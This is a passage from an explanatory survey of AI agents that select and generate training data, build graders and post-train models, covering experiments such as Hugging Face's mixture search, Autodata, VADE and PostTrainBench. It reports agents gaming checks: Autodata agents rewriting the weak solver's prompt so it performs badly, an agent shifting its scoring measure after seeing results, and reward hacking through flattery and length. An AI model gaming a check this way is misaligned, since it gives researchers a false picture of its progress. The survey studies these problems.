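Optional advice mostly changed the agent's plans: the agent would mention a sophisticated method and then adjust the ratios again, because that took less work. The rule about evidence produced better-justified changes but lower scores. Only the rule about published methods led to a policy that the agent had not otherwise found.

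In the best session under that rule, the first five methods all scored below random choice. They included grouping examples by subject, removing near copies and having a model judge quality. The agent then drew 50,000 examples from the pool, ran the model over them before any fine-tuning, and kept the 10,000 on which the model's loss was highest. This method scored 33.71.

Scores for free-form answers and for reading text in images had fallen, so the agent suspected that some high-loss examples were simply corrupt. It first tried examples of medium difficulty, which scored only 31.99. Later it went back to the hardest examples but first removed those whose replies had the most extreme loss. In outline, the new policy was:

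```python
pool = random.sample(examples, 50_000)
limit = percentile([reply_loss(x) for x in pool], 95)
usable = [x for x in pool if reply_loss(x) <= limit]
chosen = sorted(usable, key=loss, reverse=True)[:10_000]
```

This policy scored 34.86, slightly more than the 34.5 ICONS achieved with 100,000 examples. The filter added 1.15 points, nearly four times the standard deviation between random sets, so luck is unlikely to explain all of it. But the result comes from a single training run, and the same eight tests both guided the search and supplied the final score. The rule also made results vary more between sessions, raising the standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.8 points.

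Results kept improving on average when Kang and colleagues allowed up to 50 tries. Some of this improvement is also luck, since the best of 50 random sets should score about 32.6. On three other combinations of model and data pool, the agent beat random choice by only 0.4 points. The clearest success came in a small pretraining task, in which Claude Code filtered image-caption pairs for a model that learns to match the two. The model averaged 0.166 over 38 tests when trained on Claude Code's selection, 0.147 with the best published filter and 0.134 with all the data.

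### The Hugging Face mixture experiment

*Autoresearch for Data* (2026), by Drugov, Niklaus and colleagues at Hugging Face, describes a search with fewer but much larger trials. The team gave Claude Code, running Opus 5, a budget of 11,000 H100-hours to improve the data mixture for a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model. Each trial took about 38 hours on eight chips, or 304 H100-hours.

The agent started from FineVision, a pool of 24.2 million examples from 185 sources. Five researchers had spent months building and tuning it, using more than 200,000 H100-hours. The strongest mixture they had found, which served as the baseline, simply shuffled all the sources together. After people had built the tools and locked the training and scoring code, the agent could change the data in five ways:

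- It could filter examples by properties such as length, number of images or how well the text matched the picture.
- It could divide training into stages with different mixtures.
- It could set the number of examples, and so how often the model saw each one.
- It could have another model, Gemma 4 31B, write new questions and answers about images.
- It could import data from an outside catalogue of about 121 million examples.

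The harness started a new session whenever a job finished or failed, because keeping one open for 38 hours while a model trained would have been wasteful. Each session began with no memory of the last, so the agent relied on four files. The first contained the rules, the second recorded every run's recipe and scores, and the third was a log of what the agent had tried and concluded in earlier sessions. Before finishing a session, the agent updated the log and saved its next intended step in the fourth file.

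Over 64 rounds, the agent trained 19 models and lost seven runs to failures. It traced one failure to a single image with damaged metadata in a list of 12 million examples, without scanning the whole list. The best model averaged 62.8% on ten tests, compared with 58.8% for the baseline.

#### The faulty graders

For three days, results on ScienceQA, a test of multiple-choice school questions, contradicted the agent's expectations. Many of the answers marked wrong began with the correct letter. The agent concluded that the model was losing marks by adding explanations, and tried to fix this by changing the training data. One recipe ended training with mostly short answers, and another moved from mainly long answers to mainly short ones.

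The agent read the grading code only after getting more confusing results. The grader accepted "B" alone or with an explanation on the same line, but rejected "B" followed by a blank line and an explanation. The agent then checked the other tests and found that two gave "4." only half the marks of "4".

Drugov and colleagues rescored every run, and run 5 went from 4.6 points behind the baseline on ScienceQA to 1.6 points ahead. The agent had designed at least two recipes, at 304 H100-hours each, around a fault it could have found by reading a short piece of code. But it found the fault without help, and the researchers had not noticed it.

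#### Which run won

Run 5 was the best by Hugging Face's measure, the plain average of the ten tests at one checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training). The 62.8% comes from that run. By the agent's own measure, run 11 was the best. It repeated scarce data, moved from long answers to short ones, and kept only the two thirds of each image source in which the text best matched the picture.

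The researchers deliberately didn't give the agent a measure, so it had to invent its own. It divided each score by the baseline's score, averaged this ratio over the last three checkpoints, and then averaged the results over 11 scores. Dividing by the baseline's score gives more weight to tests where the baseline scored low. A one-point gain counts as 3.3% if the baseline scored 30, but as 1.25% if it scored 80.

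Either measure is defensible, but the agent kept changing the one it used. It once averaged all 19 available scores, which counted one test seven times, and it changed the range of checkpoints several times, most recently after run 13. Changing a measure after seeing results makes it easier for a run to come out ahead by luck, because one version may happen to favour it. People can prevent this by choosing one measure before the first trial and keeping it.

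#### Tests that the agent could read

The agent could also read the test questions, though it couldn't train on their images. Before one trial, it went through all 2,114 questions in a test of visual perception and found that 84% were about recognising famous people, places, artworks or printed text. It therefore cut general questions about images from 22% of the mixture to 12%, and captions from 11% to 5%.

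This was sensible given the goal, but it fitted the mixture to those tests, and without an unseen test we can't tell how much of the gain was general. Hugging Face checked for leaked test images but not for leaked text, even though more than half of the ScienceQA questions have no image. The baseline came from the same pool, so it could also contain leaked questions, but only the agent could have increased the share of a source that contained them.

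#### The tool it barely used

The researchers expected the agent to gain most from writing new questions and answers. After noticing that the code for the question-writing tool wasn't locked, the agent improved the tool but never used it for a large job. It had calculated that eight chips could process about 57,000 images a day, or 0.6% of a typical mixture, which was too little to affect the score measurably.

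Drugov and colleagues call this "a bit short-sighted" and suggest that 2 million new examples might have helped. At 12 seconds per image, writing them would have taken about 6,700 H100-hours, the same compute as 22 training runs. The total budget was 11,000 H100-hours, so the agent's decision looks reasonable, although a smaller model might have written the examples faster.

The agent also argued that the number of distinct examples mattered little. Run 10 used the same sources and proportions as run 5 but went through a list of 3 million examples almost four times, while run 5 used over 8.3 million distinct examples. On the agent's measure, run 10 finished 3.6% above the baseline and run 5 4.9% above.

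### Experiments with text

The closest text-only equivalent is *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a search for pretraining data. Agents running GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro wrote programs to select 2.6% of the documents in ClimbMix, 400 billion tokens of English web text that Nvidia had already filtered and balanced. The programs could use each document's length, variety of wording, topic, format and difficulty.

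The system tested each program by training four copies of a 125-million-parameter model, each with a different seed, on a sample of the data the program selected. A training run took about ten minutes on one H100 chip, so each agent could try 200 programs. One set of searches looked for programs whose data produced models that best predicted held-out text from the pool, measured in bits per byte. Another looked for programs whose data produced models with high scores on CORE, an average of 22 tests on which guessing scores zero.

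The best program for predicting text worked as follows:

1. It chose a third of the documents at random, to keep the selection broad.
2. It scored other candidates, favouring varied wording and typical length. Predictable text also scored well, but mainly if its wording was varied, because repetitive boilerplate is predictable too.
3. It adjusted the scores so that common combinations of topic and format didn't crowd out rare ones.
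4. It put the candidates into groups of three, added some random noise to their scores, and took the winner of each group.

Meng and colleagues then trained larger models on the selections.

| Selection method | Bits per byte, 125M model (lower is better) | Bits per byte, 1.3B model | CORE, 1.3B model (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.9484 | 0.7055 | 0.261 |
| DCLM's quality classifier | 0.9954 | 0.7499 | 0.247 |
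| Filter by difficulty | 0.9605 | 0.7267 | 0.254 |
| RegMix | 0.9550 | 0.7124 | 0.257 |
| Agent's program for bits per byte | 0.9475 | 0.7065 | 0.265 |
| Agent's program for CORE | 0.9529 | 0.7064 | 0.273 |

The agents' programs beat the methods that people had designed, but so did random choice. The larger model also predicted held-out text slightly better when trained on randomly chosen text than on the agents' selections. The differences in CORE were not statistically significant at any size. Measuring bits per byte on the held-out text also favours random choice, because that text came from the same pool and a random sample resembles it most closely. An agent's selections might help more with a pool that people had not already filtered.

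As in Curation-Bench, each agent favoured certain methods. GPT-5.5 chose the best examples from small groups in 91% of its programs, while the other two agents used quotas in 87.5% of theirs. Gemini hardly ever used the topic and format labels.

Balancing subjects is hard when choosing text for fine-tuning. In ParetoRSI-Gym, Wang and colleagues had agents choose data for five domains over five rounds, and scored the models on tests the agents never saw. Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, raising the average score by 2.3 points. With one base model, its selections raised the medicine score by 14.8 points but lowered the mathematics score by 4.3.

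On average, the agents hardly changed each domain's share of the mixture from one round to the next, even though they saw a separate score for each of the five domains. In 43 of 45 cases, a domain's best score came in a different round from the best overall score. Handing over a single model for all five domains lowered scores by an average of 2.0 points per domain.

### How noise limits the search

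A model's score can change for reasons unrelated to the quality of its data. One is the choice of test questions. If a model's true accuracy is p, its score on n questions has a 95% margin of error of about

±1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of lessons from reinforcement learning, describes choosing among checkpoints with a 36-question test. When the team retested on 500 examples, the best scores fell by 7 to 11 points. For an accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 points with 36 questions and 4 points with 500.

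Longer tests don't remove the variation that comes from training. In the Hugging Face experiment, the agent compared the last five checkpoints of each run. On ScienceQA, the standard deviation between checkpoints was 5.9% of the baseline's score, five times the error from the choice of questions. On four of the tests, scores varied about as much between checkpoints of one recipe as between seven recipes. Comparing recipes at a single checkpoint could therefore give almost no evidence of which was better on those tests.

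The agent averaged three checkpoints to reduce the noise. If their errors were independent, this would divide the noise by √3, to 0.034 on ScienceQA. But checkpoints from one run share their starting weights and data order, so their average gives only a rough idea of how a second run of the same recipe would turn out. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that, in experiments with text models, tests whose scores vary a lot across the final checkpoints also tend to vary when the starting weights or data order change.

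A surer remedy is to train each recipe several times. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d between two recipes, an agent needs about

16 · σ² / d²

runs of each, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. In Curation-Bench, σ is about 0.3, so two runs of each policy would be enough to detect a difference of one point. Detecting a difference of 0.3 would take 16 runs of each, and many of the changes that the agents kept were smaller than that.

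The compute needed to confirm a difference between recipes rises quickly with model size. The Hugging Face agent estimated the noise in its overall measure at about 0.008. If that is the standard deviation between runs, then confirming the difference of 0.013 between runs 5 and 10 would take about six runs of each recipe, or some 3,600 H100-hours. That is a third of the whole budget for one question about repetition. Meng and colleagues could run each program four times because their trial models trained in ten minutes, but the advantage in bits per byte they found in these trials had disappeared at 1.3 billion parameters.

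## Writing training data that does not yet exist

Selection can only draw on what a data pool already contains. The pool may lack function calls nested four levels deep, problems at the right difficulty for a particular small model, or a record of an agent repairing a certain program, because nobody has written them. Experts could write the missing data, but Yang and colleagues point out that expert work is expensive and hard to scale. A model can write the data instead, and developers already use models this way at the scale of pretraining. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-trillion-token mixture for which DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, most of them reworded web text.

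A model can create training data by rewording existing text, writing questions with answers, or building tasks along with programs that grade them. It can also attempt tasks and use the records of its attempts as data. The general method dates from *Self-Instruct* (2022), in which a base model wrote new tasks and answers, a filter removed the poor ones, and the same model learned to follow instructions by training on the rest. The process started from 175 human-written instructions, according to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023).

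### One problem, from draft to training set

Suppose an agent is preparing mathematics problems for a small model, and one draft asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 6 or 10 but not by 15. The draft goes through five steps:

1. A strong model writes the problem, often starting from a document or an existing problem.
2. The trained model attempts it several times. Here, three of eight attempts give 200, four give 167 and one gives 233.
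3. A program works out the answer independently of the attempts.
4. The agent keeps the problem if the trained model solves it sometimes but not always.
5. The agent compares the problem with those it has already kept and discards near copies.

For the third step, one line of code is enough:

```python
sum((n % 6 == 0 or n % 10 == 0) and n % 15 != 0 for n in range(1, 1001))  # 200
```

Choosing the most common answer would have given 167, which is wrong. The four attempts that gave it counted the 233 numbers divisible by 6 or 10, then subtracted all 66 multiples of 15, although only 33 of those multiples were among the 233. In the last step, the agent should replace every number with a placeholder before comparing problems, because models often repeat a problem with different numbers.

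The fourth step matters because reinforcement learning usually compares attempts at the same problem. In GRPO, a common method, each attempt gets the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the average over the group, and s is the standard deviation. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses this method with groups of eight. With three correct attempts, r̄ is 0.375 and s is 0.484, so each correct attempt gets +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If the model solves the problem 0 or 8 times, every rᵢ equals the average, all the weights are zero, and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Fine-tuning on correct attempts has a similar limit, since 0 of 8 leaves nothing to imitate and 8 of 8 leaves only what the model already does reliably.

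If the model's true chance of success is p, a group of eight contains both right and wrong attempts with probability

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 98% for p = 0.375, 57% for p = 0.1 and only 8% for p = 0.01, so most of the computation spent on very hard problems is wasted. Eight failures can also mean that the reference answer is wrong.

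Avoiding problems that are too easy or too hard seems to matter more than the exact range of difficulty. *VeriGraph* (2026) describes keeping problems with a success rate between 0.1 and 0.8, or one to six correct attempts out of eight. *QUBRIC* (2026) compares narrower ranges. Items that the model passed 20% to 50% of the time gave the best results on a general chat test, but items it passed 40% to 60% of the time gave the best results on a legal test. Difficulty also changes as the model learns. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes accounting for this by filtering the data again with the current model between major stages of training.

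### Rewording text for pretraining

Pretraining uses too many documents to test each one this way. Developers instead have a model rewrite millions of web pages using the same instruction. The model changes a page's form, for example by turning an article about tides into a tutorial, whereas DataEvolve's cleaner was meant to preserve the original wording.

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared instructions, generator models and source texts. In most experiments, a 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 reworded pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier had scored 4 or 5. The researchers then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, half reworded and half original, and averaged its scores on 12 tests.

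| What the generator made from each page | Average score |
|---|---|
| A mathematics problem with a worked solution | 15.31 |
| A table and a question about it | 14.83 |
| Varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| A list of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| A step-by-step tutorial | 14.30 |
| A continuation of the page | 13.73 |
| An encyclopedia-style paraphrase | 13.14 |
| A summary | 13.01 |
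| No rewording, DCLM pages | 13.77 |
| No rewording, the FineWeb pages used as the source | 11.82 |

Formats that set out a page's content explicitly as steps, tables or questions did better than plain paraphrase. Larger generators hardly helped. With the mathematics instruction, scores were 13.80 for Gemma's 270-million-parameter version, 15.31 for the 1-billion version and 14.76 for the 27-billion version. Changing the random seed moved scores by 0.16 to 0.49, so the largest generator was not clearly worse than the 1-billion one, but it needed much more computation. The pattern held when the trained model had 6.2 billion parameters. However, one older instruction, which asks the generator to plan before rewriting, worked better with a 4-billion-parameter generator.

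The generator's model family mattered more than its size. Across the four best new formats, SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged 16.55, while five other families of similar size scored between 14.49 and 15.54. SmolLM2's own training had included rewriting tasks. In a sample of 1,000 mathematics problems, Qwen 3 followed the required layout every time, while SmolLM2 completed only 68% of its solutions, so an agent that judged generators by how well they followed instructions would have picked Qwen 3. But SmolLM2's output was more varied. Its most common opening appeared three times, while 115 of Qwen 3's outputs opened with identical text.

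Good original text remained important. Training on reworded tutorials alone gave a score of 12.32, compared with 14.30 when original pages made up half the data. In a separate test, mixtures with 60% to 80% synthetic text performed best. Original pages also guard against the degradation that repeated training on model output can cause. If the original half was good, the reworded half could come from poor pages. That combination scored 12.99, 1.17 points more than good pages alone.

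Some of the gain probably comes from practice at the format of the tests. The table format scored 18.7 points higher than DCLM on SQuAD, a reading test, and that difference alone adds about 1.6 points to the average. On HellaSwag, a test about everyday scenes, it scored lower than DCLM, 7.66 against 9.25. Niklaus and colleagues checked for leaked test questions and found fewer matches in the reworded text than in the original. But they searched for shared word sequences, a method that misses reworded questions.

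FinePhrase is a data set of 486 billion tokens that SmolLM2 generated in the four formats. Generating it took about 14,700 H100-hours, which would cost about $44,000 at $3 an hour. An earlier project, REWIRE, used a 70-billion-parameter generator and needed roughly 352,000 H100-hours for 400 billion tokens.

### Autodata

For post-training, a fixed instruction often produces questions that are too easy or too hard for the model being trained. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system of the same name that uses each unsuitable question to write a better one. The system shares only its name with the pretraining experiment by Meng and colleagues.

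Kimi K2.6 runs the main agent, the challenger that writes questions, and the verifier that checks them and grades answers. The weak solver is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, which will later train on the data. The strong solver is the 397-billion-parameter version. For questions about computer science, they work as follows:

1. The challenger reads a research paper and writes some context, a question, a reference answer and a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for grading.
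2. The verifier rejects the question if the context gives away the answer or the rubric is inadequate.
3. Each solver answers three times, and the verifier scores the answers against the rubric.
4. The main agent accepts the question if the strong solver averages at least 65%, the weak solver averages below 50%, and the gap is at least 20 points.
5. Otherwise, the main agent explains what went wrong and asks for a question from a different angle.

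An accepted question took 6.6 rounds on average. Four fifths of the failed rounds produced questions that were too easy. First drafts were usually requests for a general summary, and later ones were about particular steps of an algorithm or design choices. The two solvers scored 67.7% and 69.6% on questions written with a single prompt, and 45.8% and 77.2% on the accepted questions. More than 10,000 papers yielded 2,800 accepted questions, of which 1,300 passed a final quality check.

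Law had the opposite problem, because questions written from court opinions with a single prompt were so hard that the weak solver averaged 15.9%. On many of them, it scored zero in at least four of five attempts. The thresholds for computer science would have accepted most of these questions, because the gap between the solvers was already 56 points. The researchers therefore used a model as a judge, which read the pattern of scores and decided whether each question was suitable for reinforcement learning. The weak solver's average rose to 28.3%, and the share of questions that the judge rated highly suitable rose from 4.8% to 52%.

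Autodata wrote harder mathematics and physics problems based on an existing synthetic collection. In each field, the researchers trained the weak solver on equal numbers of examples from Autodata and from the simpler method.

| Field and test | Before training (%) | Simpler method (%) | Autodata (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, questions from the simpler method | 63.0 | 72.7 | 77.4 |
| Computer science, questions from Autodata | 36.6 | 50.0 | 63.2 |
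| Law, PRBench-Legal | 28.0 | 37.7 | 44.1 |
| Mathematics and physics, Principia benchmark | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.5 |

The law result is the most convincing because experts wrote the test's grading criteria and GPT-5, which had no part in making the data, graded the answers. The trained model also beat the strong solver, which scored 40.4%. In computer science, Kimi wrote the questions and graded both the training attempts and the test, so the trained model may partly have learned Kimi's preferences. In mathematics and physics, Autodata's advantage over the existing problems was 0.4 points, or about eight problems out of 2,113. On one set of validation problems, over half of the newly correct answers came from attempts that had previously run out of tokens.

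The comparisons used equal numbers of examples but did not equalise the computation spent writing them. In mathematics and physics, training on both sets together scored 51.2%, slightly less than training on Autodata's problems alone, so the extra data did not help. The system depends on models much stronger than the one it trains, but a single model could also act as both solvers, with more computation or extra information when it acts as the strong one. The method would then be close to self-play.

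#### The outer loop

Kulikov and colleagues also automated changes to the procedure. An outer loop keeps many versions of the agents' instructions and repeatedly picks one to improve. Each 10-percentage-point increase in a version's success rate makes it about 2.7 times as likely to be picked. One agent reads the records of failed questions and diagnoses the cause, and another edits the instructions. The loop keeps the edited version only if it scores higher than the version it was based on when both are tested on separate validation papers.

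Over 233 iterations, the share of questions that met the criteria for separating the solvers rose from 62.1% to 79.6%. The edits stopped the context from revealing a paper's solution, removed criteria that subtracted marks, which had often misfired, and fixed formatting errors in the rubrics. Another edit required that questions be impossible to answer without reading the paper. The researchers had already found that some questions depended more on particular experimental figures than on reasoning, and this rule could encourage more of them. The 79.6% figure is only indirect evidence that a model would learn more from the questions, because it measures how often they separated the solvers.

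Agents sometimes met the criteria by cheating. In some runs, they changed the weak solver's prompt to tell it to be weak, which widened the gap without improving the question. The researchers responded by tightening the limits on what the agents could change.

### Tasks and their graders

Each task used to train an agent needs a starting environment (such as a folder of code), a request and a grader. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes how experts built 1,700 such tasks. When a task changes existing code, some hidden tests fail on the original version and pass once the requested feature works. Other tests pass on the original version and must still pass after the change, which helps catch damage to existing features. For office tasks, the grader in *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026) inspects the files and application data that the agent leaves behind.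 It first checks that the required files exist and the source files are intact, then scores each part of the task.

A model can write a task's environment, request and grader, but the first version often doesn't work. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), an agent could complete only 48.6% of the tasks in web environments written by a model. Three rounds of automatic checks and repairs raised that to 90.7%. Without such checks, an agent's failure could mean either that the task is impossible or that it is very hard.

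Working backwards from a known answer prevents many of these faults. The *AutoGym* (2026) system defines the valid solutions and the checks before it builds the environment. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) uses existing scientific software as the answer key. An agent has to reconstruct a program, and its version must give the same results as the original on hidden inputs, so nobody has to write a grader for each task. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that also tests the grader. It creates outcomes whose correct verdicts are known, runs the grader on them, and repairs the grader if its verdicts are wrong. For a flight-booking task, these outcomes might include a correct booking and one for the wrong day.

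Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *VADE*, apply the same idea to open-ended work in finance and law. One task concerns a bank whose reserve for bad loans rose 33% in six months, and asks whether this means that its loans had become riskier. They hadn't necessarily, because total lending had grown 39% and the reserve had fallen from 1.37% to 1.31% of loans. VADE builds such a task in this order:

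1. One agent collects quotations from company filings and works out an analysis. Ordinary code checks each quotation against its source and repeats all the arithmetic.
2. A second agent gets the quotations but not the conclusions, and works out its own.
3. A third agent compares the two analyses, reopens the evidence, and traces each difference to a fault in the task or a mistake by the second agent.
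4. Only when the analyses agree does an agent write the question and a list of what a correct answer must and must not contain.

Writing the question last made the tasks more reliable. In 20 trials where the question was written first, 15 answers seemed to pass verification, but five of those had needed details corrected beforehand. When the question was written last, one of the same 20 needed such a correction.

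Two reviewers with finance backgrounds checked 186 tasks and found that 93.5% needed no substantial revision. Nine of the other 12 had unfair grading criteria. Fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model on successful attempts at 400 tasks raised its pass rate from 6.7% to 21.3% on 75 unseen tasks, and from 29.6% to 51.9% on the public questions of an outside finance test.

This reliability takes a lot of computation. The median task used 24.4 million tokens, mostly from GPT-5.6 Sol, and over three quarters of the finished tasks needed repairs. Checking tasks also seems to require a stronger model than solving them. When Qwen3.8-27B redid the 81 model steps behind one finance task, its work was usable without changes in 27 of them, compared with 57 in the original run. It sometimes identified a conflict in the evidence, gave a reason to dismiss it and approved the task.

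### Recording and sorting an agent's attempts

Once tasks and graders exist, an agent can produce data by attempting them. *AgentWorld* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that records these attempts by saving the model's input and output at each call. Because the software sits between the agent's harness and the model, it can record Codex, Claude Code and other harnesses without changes to the training code. It records a tool's result only if the harness passes that result back to the model.

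AgentWorld groups repeated attempts at a task and releases them for training only when all of them have finished. It keeps complete failed attempts as well as successful ones, because GRPO needs both to compare. Before training, people or automatic evaluators can remove attempts that are incomplete, outdated or low-quality.

Training Qwen3-4B with GRPO on such records raised its score from 53% to 84% on GSM8K, from 3% to 75% on unseen household tasks in a text game, and from 5% to 16% on 100 software repairs. The experiment did not compare sorted records with unsorted ones, so the gains show that the recording works but not how much the sorting adds.

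Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CURATEEVO*, put the sorting itself under an agent's control. Their system, CurateEvo, starts from a fixed collection of recorded attempts and a program that turns them into training data. In each round, it trains Qwen3-4B on the program's output and tests it on held-out tasks. A coding agent running GPT-5.4 then studies the failed attempts. If the model often chose the wrong tool, for instance, the agent might rewrite the program to add examples of choosing correctly, remove misleading records or repair weak ones. A second revision cuts repetitive and overlong material. The system aims to maximise

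J = P − λC

where P is the trained model's score, C grows with the amount of training data, and λ is 0.3. If J doesn't improve, the system returns to the previous program.

After three rounds, CurateEvo had the best average over three tests of tool use. The figures below are averages calculated from the individual scores.

| Method | Annotated attempts | Real users' sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on raw records | 24.2 | 21.8 |
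| EnvScaler, the best earlier method (8-billion-parameter model) | 45.3 | 43.5 |
| CurateEvo without the revision based on failures | 42.9 | 40.4 |
| CurateEvo (4-billion-parameter model) | 50.3 | 47.7 |

Studying the failures added about seven points. Some of the improvement comes from notes that the program compiles for the model to look up while it works, rather than from training. Without those notes, the score on annotated attempts was 47.6. The researchers chose the value of λ that gave the best average, apparently on the same three tests, so the final scores may be slightly too high.

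### What a machine can check

All these methods depend on telling good output from bad, but pretraining tolerates more errors than reinforcement learning does. SmolLM2 left nearly a third of its sampled mathematics solutions unfinished, yet the models pretrained on its text were the best. In reinforcement learning, the grader's scores determine which behaviour the model repeats.

Code and mathematics suit synthetic data because a program can check an attempt by running the code or computing the answer. This grader doesn't have to be perfect. If it accepts a correct attempt with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, correct attempts score higher on average whenever t is greater than f, so random errors slow learning but don't reverse it. Consistent errors are worse because the model learns to produce whatever the grader wrongly accepts. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld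 and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites an experiment in which making half of the graders too lenient lowered the model's true ability by 7 points.

Graders for code can accept bad solutions or reject correct ones. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) gives examples of graders that rewarded unfinished work and others that rejected correct solutions because the reference answer was wrong. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 873 training examples that had passed their tests, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes. When models wrote extra tests to catch such mistakes, 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct solution. An agent should therefore run every new test on a known correct solution before using it.

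Even a proof checker can't detect when a specification fails to capture what was intended. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes filtering out specifications that were inaccurate, gave away the solution or were too easy, which left 196 of 677 programming problems from one source.

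Writing style has no single correct answer to check against, so developers usually have a model grade it using a rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) warns that the resulting score only approximates quality, and that training too heavily on it teaches the model to raise its score without improving its writing. According to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models can gain higher scores through flattery, self-praise and extra length. Having a second, stronger grader score the same answers can reveal the problem, but it may share some of the first grader's preferences.

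Advice is also hard to grade, because its effects may not be clear for years. If someone is advised to change jobs, for example, nobody can observe what would have happened had they chosen differently. A program can check whether the advice gives the correct notice period, but not whether the advice was wise.

Facts that a model writes from memory are also hard to check. A model can give the same false answer every time, so asking it a question eight times only shows how consistent its answers are. VADE avoids this problem by linking each part of an answer to a quotation, which limits it to questions that its collected documents can answer. For anything more recent or obscure, the agent has to find a source before it writes.

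## How well agents do the whole job

An agent that can do each step of data preparation may still do the whole job badly, because it also has to divide limited time between them and notice when an early mistake is spoiling later steps. Researchers test the whole job by giving an agent a base model, a goal and a computing budget, then scoring the model it returns.

### PostTrainBench

Several later tests use elements of PostTrainBench, which Rank and colleagues released in March 2026. The agent gets a base model, a target test, internet access and one H100 chip for ten hours. It gets no starter code, training data or recommended settings, and nobody answers its questions. It can find or write data, use any training method, and run the target test any number of times. It may not train on the test's questions, change the scoring program, or hand in a model that somebody else has post-trained.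 Another model checks each run's code for violations, and any flagged run gets the score of the untouched base model.

There are 28 jobs, one for each combination of four base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) and seven tests. Claude Code running Opus 4.6 was the best agent in the March results. Scores below are averages over the four base models.

| Test | Subject | Base models (%) | Base models shown a few examples (%) | Models trained by Opus 4.6 (%) | Official instruct models (%) |
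|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| GSM8K | school arithmetic | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HumanEval | short Python functions | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| BFCL | function calls | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard | creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| HealthBench-Easy | health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
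| Overall | weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The overall score gives each test a weight proportional to

1 / (official instruct score − base score)

so a point counts for more on a test where official post-training gained little. With these weights, closing the whole gap between base and official models on any one test adds about 6.2 points. Opus 4.6 therefore closed an average of 36% of the gap.

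About 60% of its gain came from two tests, function calling and GPQA. GPQA is a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score 25%. The base models scored 8.5% on it because they often failed to answer in the expected form. After training, they scored 25.5%, so on average they had learned to give an answer but were choosing little better than at random.

The official models are a demanding comparison, because their developers had teams of specialists and used thousands of chip-hours for post-training. Rank and colleagues report no scores for people working under the same limits as the agents, so we can't tell from the results whether a skilled engineer with one chip and ten hours would have beaten Opus 4.6.

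### How much the models learned

Base models scored 18.1% when the prompt contained a few solved examples, 10.6 points more than without them. Their weights had not changed, so they already had the knowledge behind those answers and needed only to see what a good answer looked like. By comparison, Opus 4.6 gained 15.7 points by training the models.

The rest of the agent's lead comes from the function-calling test, where training worked very well and examples in the prompt barely helped. If we leave that test out and rescale the other weights, the models trained by Opus 4.6 average 18.9%, the base models shown examples average 19.4%, and the official models average 48.4%. So on the other six tests together, up to ten hours of agent-run training achieved about as much as adding examples to the prompt.

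The comparison isn't exact. When Rank and colleagues tested the base models with examples, they also dropped the chat format that all the other models had to use, and base models handle that format badly. A model that answers properly without examples is also more useful than one that needs them.

The averages also hide large differences between base models. Qwen3-4B solved 74.4% of the GSM8K problems when shown examples, so an agent training it for arithmetic mostly had to bring out an ability it already had. Gemma-3-4B solved 0.5% of the HumanEval problems under the same conditions, and in that case an agent's training clearly added to what the model could do.

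Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching base models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought that approaching 50% would probably take learning from stronger models, reinforcement learning, or new training methods. Few agents tried such ambitious methods. All the agents relied mainly on fine-tuning, and only the Claude agents added reinforcement learning, which Sonnet 4.6 used on a third of its jobs. Agents put most of their effort into revising the data and settings, sometimes writing ten versions of the same training script.

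Many agents also stopped early. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two or three hours. Longer runs tended to score higher, although Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours. Rank and colleagues abandoned an experiment that gave agents 20 hours because the agents often quit before using ten.

### One run from start to finish

In one published run, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 had to train Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval. It listed seven tasks, checked the time and the chip, and found that the base model solved none of 20 problems. It then searched the web for a public set of programming exercises and wrote a training script with an imperfect filter for leaked test questions.

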